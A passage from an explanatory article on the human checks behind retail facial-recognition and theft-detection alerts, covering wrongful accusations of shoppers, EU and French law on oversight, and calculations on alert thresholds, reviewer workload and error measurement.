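Both sides can be right about the cause. If the alert was correct, a better matching algorithm would not have helped Arnold. But the managers would have had no reason to approach him without an alert, and the vendor can change how long alerts stay visible, what pictures they contain and what staff must confirm before acting. The companies also cite the human check as evidence that the system is safe, but their 99.98% accuracy figure leaves out the mistakes people make in shops. It therefore does not measure how often the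 system and staff together accuse an innocent person, which is what a customer needs to know.

### When the check works and the police still come

A human reviewer can correctly cancel an alert and still fail to stop the response to it. On 20 October 2025, gun-detection software at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, raised an alert about a 16-year-old student who had been holding a crisp packet. According to the principal's letter to families, the school district's safety staff reviewed the alert, confirmed that there was no weapon and cancelled it. The principal reportedly did not realise this and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the student.

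The vendor, Omnilert, said afterwards that its process had worked as intended. Facewatch took a similar position on East Dulwich. Omnilert's claim may be true in a narrow sense, because the software sent the alert for human review and a person reviewed it. But cancelling the alert did not stop everyone who could act on it.

The same problem could arise if shop alerts go directly to the police. According to SmarterArticles, the Guardian reported in July 2026 that Facewatch was preparing to alert police to matches with its most serious watchlist entries in an average of four seconds. That is barely enough time for a person to compare two photographs. If a reviewer rejected the match a minute later, the shop and the police would have to receive the correction before an officer reached the customer. In October Facewatch began testing a separate service that sends case files to participating police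 forces. This leaves more time for checking, but a shop's mistaken accusation could still become part of a police investigation.

### Clearing one's name

People wrongly accused often struggle to find out what the accusation is. Clayton rang the number on the Facewatch poster, and a recording told him to send an email. Indge received automated replies and reference numbers until she wrote to the chief executive of Sainsbury's, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Βρετανία*, a Greek report.

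Rajah had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph of himself to learn that he was not on its list. Facewatch said it deletes these after confirming a person's identity. It needs some proof of identity, or anyone could ask whether a neighbour was on the list. But because Rajah was not on it, he could learn only that the mistake lay elsewhere. Facewatch told him that it "did not play any part" in staff approaching him and referred him back to the supermarket, as Retail Gazette's *Facial recognition* reported. He told the Guardian that he could find no official way to complain, according to Libertatea's *Cum au fost umiliți clienți nevinovați în magazinele din Marea Britanie*.

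Shops have generally responded with apologies and small vouchers. The shop that stopped Clayton offered him £100, without admitting liability, if he kept the incident confidential. He refused the agreement, which would have kept his case out of the newspapers.

Sanders complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, and had heard nothing after seven months. In an earlier investigation, the ICO told Facewatch in February 2022 that it had breached data protection law in eight respects, including fairness and its handling of data about alleged crimes, according to SmarterArticles. The ICO closed that case in 2023 without demanding further action, satisfied that preventing crime was a legitimate purpose. Its decision does not show that individual watchlist entries are accurate. In May 2026 the ICO said it would publish more guidance for retailers.

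Big Brother Watch says people barred from shops through watchlists have no effective right of appeal. The Rite Aid settlement partly addresses this by requiring written notice and written replies to complaints. Notice would have helped Sanders most, provided it came while B&M still had the video. It would not have helped Rajah or Arnold, who needed someone at the store to recheck the alert before making them leave.

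### How often it happens

The published cases show that each kind of failure can occur, but not how often. Many shoppers who leave embarrassed will never contact a journalist, and some may accept a voucher and stay silent. A real thief may also claim to be innocent, so a disputed accusation is not always a mistake.

Outsiders often cannot tell what went wrong. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* describes a woman who had to leave a Budgens shop because she had supposedly stolen "loads of meat" the week before, although she had not been there for months. The shop might have listed the wrong woman, the software might have wrongly matched her with someone else, or staff might have misread an alert about another customer. The companies hold the records that could show which explanation is right, and they have an interest in which one the public believes.

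Fisher's rate of three errors in 500,000 would mean about two wrongful approaches among the alerts from January to June 2026. In the New Zealand trial, staff approached someone after about half the alerts, and about 1% of those approaches were known to be wrong. The same rates in Britain would mean about 1,500 wrongful approaches in those six months. The actual number may be higher or lower, since British shops use different software, watchlists and checks.

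Sainsbury's says it logs reported misidentifications. If it published that log along with the number of alerts and approaches, outsiders could calculate a minimum error rate for its stores. A better estimate would require the company to take a random sample of approaches and have someone outside the store compare each customer with the alert and the original evidence. That estimate would also include wrongly stopped customers who never complained.

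## Designing a human check that works

A human check protects shoppers only if the reviewer can realistically reject an alert and the rejection changes what happens next. The reviewer needs time to watch the clip, enough information and competence to judge it, the authority to reject the alert, and no reason to expect punishment for doing so.

A shop can lack any of these and still tell customers truthfully that a person reviews every alert. A cashier with a long queue may have full authority but no time to review the alert. A remote reviewer who sees only a six-second clip can't know whether the shopper paid. Punishment is easy to overlook because it can look like ordinary management. If a manager asks a guard to explain every theft that followed a rejected alert, but never asks about the customers he approached by mistake, the guard will learn to approve alerts. A bonus for catching thieves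 would have the same effect.

Everyone who received an alert also has to be told if a reviewer rejects it, which did not happen with the cancelled gun alert at the school in Maryland.

### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

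These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that an amending law has postponed them. The new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III is 2 December 2027.

Watchlist matching is on that list because it identifies people at a distance by their faces. For this use, the Act also requires, in general, that at least two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The New Zealand supermarkets already work this way. The Act doesn't cover British shops, but if it did, a reviewer at the vendor and a manager in the shop might count as the two people, provided each actually compared the pictures.

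Behaviour detection in shops is probably not high-risk. Annex III's law enforcement category covers public authorities and those acting for them, not a shopkeeper protecting stock. The category that could most plausibly apply is emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Its definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics. A vendor that advertises detecting someone who is about to steal, rather than a movement such as a hand going into a pocket, is claiming to infer an intention and could bring its product into this category.

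If behaviour detection is not high-risk, Article 14 does not apply to it, and the main European rule on the human check is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Offering a shopper a basket has no such effect, but banning them from the shop might. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that token human involvement does not exempt a decision from Article 22. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

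In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on the score. A guard who stops everyone the software flags might be in a similar position to those lenders. The comparison is imperfect, because a guard can look at the clip and the customer and judge for himself. But it suggests that what reviewers do with alerts matters more than whether the company's procedures mention a reviewer.

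The table compares these rules with the French shop-camera bill.

| What the reviewer needs | AI Act, high-risk systems | Guidelines on GDPR Article 22 | French shop bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
| Information | Ability to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | All relevant data | An alert that indicates only the detected event |
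| Competence | Competence and training | Competence | Training, including on civil liberties and ethics |
| Authority to reject | Power to disregard, reverse or stop | Power to change the decision | Permanent human control |
| No penalty for rejecting | "Support", which might cover it | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |

None of the three sets a minimum review time, and none clearly protects a reviewer who rejects an alert. A shop that wants a meaningful check will have to set these conditions itself.

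### The French bill and what happened to it

The National Assembly passed the bill on 16 February 2026 by 60 votes to 13, according to AFP's *L'Assemblée approuve les caméras algorithmiques dans les commerces contre le vol* (2026). The Assembly kept the law committee's rule that an alert may only draw attention to an event, and moved the end of the experiment from 2031 to 31 December 2027. Even if the bill became law and behaviour detection counted as high-risk, the postponed AI Act duties would overlap with the experiment for only about four weeks.

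The Assembly's text, sent to the upper house and published as the Sénat's *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l'utilisation par les commerçants d'outils d'analyse* (2026), requires the software to log alerts automatically and the shop to record what staff did about each one and who had access to it. This is an important improvement on the committee's version, which called for shops to keep a register of alerts, because an evaluator could learn much more from the new records. However, the bill does not require staff to record whether each alert was correct.

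Other parts of the bill could make the human check worse. It bars the software from linking automatically with other personal data, which protects privacy but might stop a shop from attaching the till record to an alert if that record included a loyalty card. An employee could presumably still look up the record by hand. The bill also forbids training software on shop footage, which seems to rule out the on-site retraining that helped detectors in the RetailS study.

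Under the bill, suppliers would have to test their software under conditions similar to its intended use and produce a validation report. They would not have to test the staff who review alerts, so software could pass even if staff approved nearly every false alert. The bill also does not specify what staff may do after an alert beyond "appropriate measures", which could mean anything from greeting someone to searching their bag.

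The bill has not become law. Midy told AFP that he might add its text to a government security bill, known as RIPOST, if the Senate was slow. An amendment on the Assemblée nationale website would have added the same experiment to RIPOST. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports that a joint committee of deputies and senators dropped the amendment and that the original bill is stalled. La Quadrature is a digital-rights group that campaigns against the technology, but it has no obvious reason to invent a setback for its opponents.

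The RIPOST law extended the separate experiment in public places until the end of 2030 and widened it to sites considered at risk, as Boursorama's *Protoxyde d'azote, rodéos, free parties* reported. In September 2026, France therefore had a legal basis for some camera software outside shops, but still no specific one for theft detection inside them. La Quadrature du Net says that CNIL and the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, have both found the shop software illegal, and that shops continue to install it.

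A better human check would not remove every legal obstacle. When the Constitutional Council approved the Olympic experiment in 2023, it relied on safeguards including the law's exclusion of risks to property, as Midy acknowledges in his report. The shop bill's only purpose, however, is to prevent theft. The junior interior minister, Marie-Pierre Vedrenne, raised the question of whether the bill was constitutional during the debate, although a government source told AFP that the executive supported it.

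### Can oversight rules make a bad system look acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American researcher on technology policy, reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argues that requiring human oversight does harm because it makes officials and the public more comfortable with a flawed algorithm and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the person overseeing it.

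Green wrote about governments, but the French debate contains an example of what worries him. Midy told the committee that the shopkeeper's decision remains "purely human" and that the technology is therefore a long way from Big Brother. Yet the shopkeeper looks at a particular customer because the software flagged her. In an Assemblée nationale amendment written to defeat the bill, opposition deputies said CNIL had warned that the benefits of Veesion's product did not justify the risks of false alerts and harm to civil liberties. If their summary is accurate, pointing to a human decision answers only part of CNIL's objection.

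One reply to Green is that an imperfect check is better than none. The reviewer in the example shop rejects about 89 of the day's 99 false alerts, so without a reviewer staff would approach ten times as many honest people. This is a good argument for keeping the reviewer but a weaker one for buying the software, because without the software there would be no false alerts to reject. Green compares buying the software with not buying it. If the promise of human review persuades a shop to install the system, staff still approach about ten honest people each day partly because of that promise.

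Making an identifiable person responsible for alerts can easily go wrong, even if, as some argue, somebody has to be responsible and a person is better than an algorithm. In the Sainsbury's cases, the companies blamed human error three times, while the design of the alert and the time it stayed on the screen received much less attention.

Green would keep people involved in decisions, but he wants an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that the planned oversight works in practice. The agency would then seek public approval. A shop can't put its cameras to a democratic vote, but it can test its reviewers before relying on them. Such testing seems the right response to his critique, especially where staff might detain or ban someone. If an alert leads only to an offer of help, a weak check does much less damage, so the shop needs less proof that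 the check works.

### How much time the alerts take

Checking the example shop's 115 daily alerts at 45 seconds each takes 86 minutes, or about 14% of one employee's ten-hour day. That sounds manageable.

The alerts will not arrive evenly, though. If 30 of them come in the busiest hour, they take about 22 minutes to check. Suppose the person checking them is also the cashier, has a constant queue and spends three minutes on each customer. She can then serve 12 or 13 customers in that hour instead of 20. If she finishes with each customer before looking at her phone, an alert that arrives during a sale waits an average of 90 seconds, and the suspected thief may have left before she has watched the clip.

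If the 30 alerts arrived at random, an employee with no other duties would start on each one after an average wait of only about 14 seconds. A shop might therefore pay for a dedicated reviewer at peak times and let the cashier handle alerts for the rest of the day. If the shop can't afford one, it could limit alerts at peak times to the most reliable types rather than send the cashier alerts that she will dismiss unread.

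The Comité d'évaluation found that the software's value in the Olympic trial depended on having enough staff to process the alerts and act on them. For a small shop, the cost of that time can determine whether the system is worth having. A Paris pharmacist told AFP that she pays €200 a month for theft detection and saves €4,000 of goods a year. After the subscription, that leaves €1,600 a year, or a little over €5 for each of 300 opening days. If an hour of staff time costs €16, that pays for 20 minutes of review a day, or about 27 alerts. She also said the software saved her from paying a guard, so she may be much better off than this, but a shop that never planned to hire one could lose money on the same system.

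### Sending fewer alerts

Raising the threshold is the easiest way to save staff time. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as in the earlier reviewer example, raising it enough to lower recall from 80% to 60% would cut daily false alerts from 99 to about 25. Staff would get 37 alerts a day and spend 28 minutes reviewing them. If they reviewed alerts as accurately as before, about 11 thieves and 2 or 3 honest shoppers would still be flagged, compared with 14 and 10 at the lower threshold. Precision after review would be about 81%.

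For a shop that confronts people, missing between three and four thefts a day to spare seven honest customers is clearly worthwhile. A shop that only offers help may reasonably prefer the lower threshold. A higher threshold will also do little to prevent false alerts about shoppers who put goods in their own bags and pay later, because their movements match those the software is designed to detect and may score as highly as real theft.

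Merging repeated alerts saves time without raising the threshold. If the software merges alerts about the same person, the reviewer gets one message with several clips, which together are better evidence than any one of them alone. But if it silences a camera for five minutes after each alert, it may hide a second thief. On a shelf that produces 12 alerts an hour about different shoppers at random times, there is a 63% chance of at least one more alert within those five minutes. The safer design adds new clips to the open alert and shows clearly when they involve someone else.

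A shop can also pause a camera's alerts while staff restock a shelf or a contractor works in the aisle. This prevents false positives from routine work, which no reviewer needs to see. Staff may forget to turn the alerts back on and not notice, because a lack of alerts could also mean there were no thefts. A pause should therefore end automatically, perhaps after 30 minutes, and the system should record who started it. The camera can keep recording during the pause, so staff can check the footage if stock goes missing.

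### Giving the reviewer better evidence

When a shopper puts a bottle in her bag and later pays for it, a longer clip helps more than a sharper reviewer. The clip should start early enough to show whether she picked up the bottle in the shop or brought it with her. If staff can wait, the reviewer should also see what she did afterwards and whether the till recorded the bottle.

If these steps doubled the review of every alert to 90 seconds, the example shop would spend almost three hours a day on alerts. A quick first look at every alert, followed by a fuller check of those not dismissed, would take less time. About 24 alerts would remain after the first look, and spending two more minutes on each would add 48 minutes. Keeping longer clips for the fuller check would also limit how much staff see of what innocent customers do.

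French transport operators disagreed about whether the screen should show the reason for each alert. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, wanted it to, but SNCF feared that this would influence its staff. The Comité d'évaluation listed the absence of a visible reason among the features that affected performance in the Olympic trial.

An operator who receives a wide view of a crowded platform may spend most of the available time looking for what triggered the alert, and may reject a correct alert because he never found it. But if the alert is labelled "theft" or "suspicious behaviour", he has an answer before he has looked. He may then accept a false alarm, as the students in Dixon's study did with about a third of those their aid raised.

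A shop could probably get most of what RATP wanted without the effect SNCF feared. The screen could outline the relevant person and mark the moment in the clip, but describe only the visible event, such as "hand to pocket". The reviewer would record what the person was holding and where it went before seeing the software's category and score. This adds a few seconds to each review. A shop could test this design by giving the same clips to two groups of reviewers, one with the label and one without, and comparing how many false alerts each group approved.

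### A second reviewer

A second review can take less time than the first. If the second reviewer sees only the 24 alerts that the first one passed, the extra time is 18 minutes a day. But the second reviewer then knows that a colleague has already approved every alert, which encourages agreement. Mixing in 24 alerts that the first reviewer rejected would hide the earlier decisions and reveal some of the thefts that the first reviewer missed. It would bring the extra time to 36 minutes a day.

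Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second can't make up for a clip that ends too early, as the earlier calculation with two reviewers showed. The second reviewer should therefore check something other than the clip, such as the shelf, the till or the shopper. This second check is best suited to alerts that could lead to a ban or a call to the police, because they are rare and a mistake is serious. If staff would only offer the shopper help, the delay would probably do more harm than the second check would do good.

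Police have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In *False Burglar Alarms*, a guide for American police, Rana Sampson reports that between 94% and 98% of burglar alarm calls were false. Some cities responded by requiring verification. In Salt Lake City, a private guard or another person at the scene had to confirm signs of a break-in before officers would come, and alarm calls to the police fell by about 90%.

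This is strong evidence that verification saves police time, but not that it catches as many burglars. When nearly all calls are false, any filter that stopped most calls would produce a similar fall. A burglar may also need only a few minutes, and could leave before the guard arrives. A shop faces the same trade-off between filtering out false alarms and responding in time, but has less time to check each alert.

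British police have usually required an alarm to be confirmed, for example by a second detector, sound or video, before they send an urgent response. Suppose the example shop added a shelf sensor with the same error rates as its camera software, and sent an alert only when both agreed. If their errors were independent, precision would rise from 14% to 72% before anyone looked at a clip, while recall would fall from 80% to 64%. In practice, some errors would overlap, and the sensor still couldn't distinguish an honest shopper with her own bag from a thief.

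### Keeping reviewers alert

Rotation suits a remote centre better than a shop. A reviewer who does nothing else can swap tasks with a colleague, whereas a cashier already switches between tasks far too often. The experiments on camera operators don't justify requiring a change every 20 minutes. Each handover also disrupts monitoring, because the new reviewer doesn't know which shoppers the last one was following. A centre could choose its own interval by checking whether its reviewers get worse later in their shifts.

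Inserting test events is more promising. Airports already add images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage to check that screeners are paying attention. A shop or review centre could mix staged clips of theft and of innocent behaviour with real alerts, and tell reviewers the answer straight after each decision. This would provide some of the feedback that shop staff otherwise lack, including when they have wrongly dismissed a theft.

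A few staged thefts a day can measure a reviewer's performance but won't make theft seem common. Three would raise the share of thefts among the example shop's alerts from 14% to 16%. Raising it to half would take 83 staged thefts and about an hour of extra reviewing. A reviewer who passes 18 of 20 staged thefts has a measured rate of 90%, but with so few tests, the true rate could be from about 70% to 97%.

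A guard might go looking for the actor in a test clip, so the system should reveal that the clip was a test as soon as the reviewer decides, and it should never send tests to staff on the shop floor. Managers who use test results to punish individual reviewers will encourage them to approve anything that looks like a test.

### From the alert to the right customer

Even a correct alert becomes dangerous if it stays active after the visit has ended. If most visits take ten minutes, an alert about concealment should disappear from staff phones after about ten minutes, or sooner if a camera shows the person leaving. Staff will miss some slow shoppers as a result. The system should record an expired alert as unreviewed, because counting it as rejected would make an overworked reviewer look careful. A watchlist alert may justify a little more time, but not the hour that Sainsbury's allowed.

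Staff then have to find the person. In a shop with 200 ten-minute visits an hour, about 33 people are inside at any moment. If one innocent shopper in 50 looks enough like the person in the picture to fool an employee in a hurry, there is a 48% chance that at least one of the other 32 people does. If staff also compare clothing, and one in ten of these lookalikes is dressed similarly, the chance falls to about 6%.

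The alert should include a full-length picture from today's visit as well as the stored photograph, which may be months old and show different clothes. It should also give the time and the person's last known position. Before approaching anyone, the employee should check the face, the clothes and whether the customer could have been there at that time. If any of these doesn't fit, the employee should leave the customer alone. This check takes perhaps 20 seconds, which the managers in East Dulwich had, but it will let some thieves go.

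What staff do next should depend on what they know:

| Response | What staff should have established |
|---|---|
| Greet the customer or offer a basket | The clip shows a movement that could be concealment |
| Ask at the till whether she wants to pay for the item | The clip clearly shows the item, and this is the same customer |
| Ask about the item after the last till | The till did not record it, and she still appears to have it |
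| Detain her, call the police or ban her | Somebody has checked the whole sequence, from shelf to exit, and considered her explanation |

Offers of help can become harassment if the same people keep getting them. If a customer shops three times a week with her own bag and the software flags half her visits, she will receive 78 offers of help a year and eventually understand why. The shop should limit how often it acts on such alerts. It should also check who receives the offers, because a system that flags some groups more often will make them feel watched even if nobody accuses them of anything.

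In some places the law allows a guard to intervene earlier than the point given in the table, so the shop's owner has to decide whether guards should wait until a suspect has passed the till. A shop that waits will lose some goods to thieves who run, but it will make fewer false accusations and probably start fewer fights.

### What to measure, and when to switch an alert off

Precision should be measured separately for each type of alert, because an overall average can hide a type that is nearly useless. In the Olympic trial, the Comité d'évaluation found broadly satisfactory results for intrusion, direction of movement and crowd density, but very unsatisfactory results for fires and for people who had fallen.

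Suppose the example shop's 115 daily alerts divide like this:

| Alert type | Alerts a day | Thefts among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item put into clothing | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Item put into own bag | 55 | 3 | 5% |
| Item held close to the body | 20 | 1 | 5% |

The last two types have almost the same precision, but only one of them may be worth keeping. Assume that a review costs 18p of staff time, an offer of help costs £1, and each offer made to a thief saves an average of £12.50, as in the earlier example. Assume too that the reviewer can reject 90% of the false alerts about items held close to the body, because the clip usually shows the shopper putting the item in her trolley. Those alerts pay for themselves if their precision is above about 3%. False alerts about bags look just like theft, so the reviewer passes 90% of them, and the shop makes many pointless offers. Bag alerts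 therefore need a precision of about 10% to pay for themselves.

The shop should therefore keep the alerts about items held close to the body and switch off the ones about bags, at least until it can add evidence from the till. This would cut the alerts from 115 to 60 a day and the time spent on them from 86 to 45 minutes, but the software's recall would fall from 80% to 65%. The calculation leaves out the annoyance of honest customers, which would raise both break-even points. A week of records would be enough to decide, because 21 thefts among 385 bag alerts would put the true precision between about 4% and 8%, below the 10% threshold.

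Missed thefts take more work to measure. If 1% of visits to a shop involve theft, somebody would have to watch about 2,000 randomly chosen visits to find 20 thefts, or 333 hours of video at ten minutes per visit. Staged tests take much less work. If employees hid goods 40 times in different ways and the software caught 30, its recall on those tests would be 75%, with a plausible range of 60% to 86%. Detectors did better on staged thefts than on real ones in the RetailS study, so the shop should treat the result as optimistic. It can use its limited viewing time on a few shelves with high losses, but it must watch the footage before deleting it, and French shops have to delete footage within a month.

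Rejection rates are useful mainly as a warning that something has changed. In the example shop, the original reviewer rejects 79% of alerts. The reluctant reviewer, who passes only half of the true alerts, rejects 93%, and a reviewer who accepted false alerts as often as Dixon's students did would reject 57%. These rates alone can't show which reviewer is best, but if the rate rose from 79% to 93% over a few months, a manager should insert more test clips and find out why.

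Review times help to explain such a change. If clips last ten seconds and a reviewer closes most of them after three, the reviewer isn't checking. The shop should look at the spread of times, particularly at peak hours and at the end of shifts, because an average of 45 seconds can come from a few long reviews and many very short ones.

Each complaint is valuable because the shop can trace it back to the alert, the clip and the employee's decision. The shop should preserve the footage as soon as a complaint arrives. A low number of complaints proves little, so the shop should also check a random sample of cases where staff approached a customer and nobody complained.

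Before it starts using the system, the shop should decide what would make it switch off an alert type, while nobody has a reason to defend the results. British police have had a similar rule for burglar alarms, withdrawing their response from a building after three false calls in 12 months. A shop could suspend an alert type if its precision stayed below the break-even point for two weeks, if more than a tenth of its alerts expired unreviewed, or if it led to one serious wrongful accusation. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, and a busy shop may need different ones from a pharmacy. Before turning the alerts back on, the shop should fix the cause of the problem and repeat the staged tests with the usual staff at the usual busy time.
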